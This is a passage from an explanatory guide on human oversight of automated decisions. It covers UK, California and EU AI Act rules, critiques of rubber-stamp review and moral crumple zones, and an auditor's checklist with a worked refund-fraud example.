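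In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that a decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions if a person reviews it and has discretion to change it, but rubber-stamping doesn't count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, consulted on more detailed guidance in the spring of 2026 and planned to publish a final version that summer, according to Hogan Lovells.

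California spells out the test most fully. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the rule, under which a human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- analyse that output along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If no such person is involved in a significant decision, the business must give notice beforehand, offer a way to opt out (with some exceptions), and let people find out how it used the technology. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Critics complained that the definition in earlier drafts could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the regulator narrowed it to technology that replaces or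 substantially replaces human decisions.

Under the AI Act, human oversight is one duty among several, so a company that appoints a good reviewer still has to meet the rest. In California and the UK, a decision with a good enough reviewer falls outside the automated-decision rules. This exemption gives companies a reason to provide real review, or review that only looks real on paper, and customers will rarely be able to tell which they got.

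### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm it shouldn't be using and answer critics by pointing to the official who checks it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, likewise complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

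In Robodebt, the department could have put an official's signature on every letter, called the scheme supervised, and gone on billing people based on averages. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public or its representatives would then review this justification. An honest justification would have revealed the averaging that Cabinet never heard about. But the officials who wrote a misleading proposal could also have written a misleading justification, so Green's remedy needs reviewers outside the agency who can inspect the method itself.

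In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A caseworker who must approve 200 fraud findings a day is in a similar position, because her name is on every finding but she has only about two minutes to review each one.

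Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want a person involved, because accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. Someone accused of fraud needs a person who will listen, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 fraud findings, of which 100 are wrong. Twenty of the wrongly accused ask for a hearing, and the hearings clear 18 of them. The share of the original 1,000 findings that are wrong falls only from 10% to 8.2%, which would look like a small effect in an experiment on accuracy. But 18 people are cleared of a false accusation, and the agency learns how its system failed in their cases.

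This reply is persuasive for hearings, where a person brings facts that the system never had. It is much weaker as a defence of a routine signature, which gives the accused no chance to speak. It also doesn't address the other 82 people. Michigan reversed 70% of the cases that nobody had appealed, so an agency that offers hearings still has to check a sample of uncontested findings.

### A checklist for auditors

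Companies often have little to show that their oversight is real. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. An auditor should ask for records of actual decisions:

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cases where the reviewer changed the result alone | Changing a result needs a manager's approval, but accepting it takes one click |
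| Time | Caseloads, and the time spent on each case | Reviewers finish faster than anyone could read the file |
| Information | What was on the reviewer's screen, and which records they opened | The reviewer saw only the system's score and summary |
| Competence | The reviewer's answers on old cases with known outcomes | The reviewer can't explain what the score means |
| Changed decisions | How many, the reasons, and what an independent check found | Nobody records changes, or the reasons are blank |

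At the refund desk, the AI flags about 20 customers a week for suspected fraud, and a clerk decides whether to accuse each one. Refusing a $50 refund probably isn't serious enough to trigger the automated-decision rules in the EU, the UK or California, but a fraud mark that the shop shares with lenders might be. In that case, the SCHUFA ruling would make it risky in the EU to rely on a clerk who almost always agrees with the flag.

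Suppose an auditor reviews the last 13 weeks, in which the AI raised 260 flags and clerks dropped 13 and made 247 accusations. The auditor reinvestigates a random 60 of those accusations, using carrier photographs and the customers' own accounts, and finds that nine (15%) were unfounded. At that rate, about 37 of the 247 accusations were unfounded, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 64. If the clerks were right to drop all 13, they stopped 13 of about 50 wrong flags, or about 26%.

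The checklist helps to explain why. A clerk at this desk needs a manager's approval to drop a flag but can make an accusation alone, so disagreeing with the AI takes more effort than agreeing. The shop should instead let clerks drop flags alone and require a second signature for accusations. Clerks also see the AI's summary but not the customer's explanation. They should contact the customer before deciding, as Michigan's staff now can. The auditor can test clerks' competence by giving them old flags with known outcomes, including some false ones.

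According to the logs, clerks spend three minutes on each flag, or one hour a week for all 20. Investigating each flag properly takes 45 minutes, or 15 hours a week. At $24 an hour, the extra 14 hours cost $336 a week. If the extra time prevents half of the roughly 2.8 false accusations a week, the shop pays about $240 for each one it avoids. That is nearly five times the $50 cost of an ordinary refund error, but a customer wrongly accused of theft loses far more than $50.

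The record of changed decisions can also help the shop find people who may have been wrongly accused but never complained. Suppose that for seven of the 13 dropped flags, the clerk wrote that the customer shared an address with someone else in the same block of flats. The AI has apparently been treating neighbours as one person with a suspicious number of returns. The shop should correct the address matching, then reopen every accusation that relied on it.
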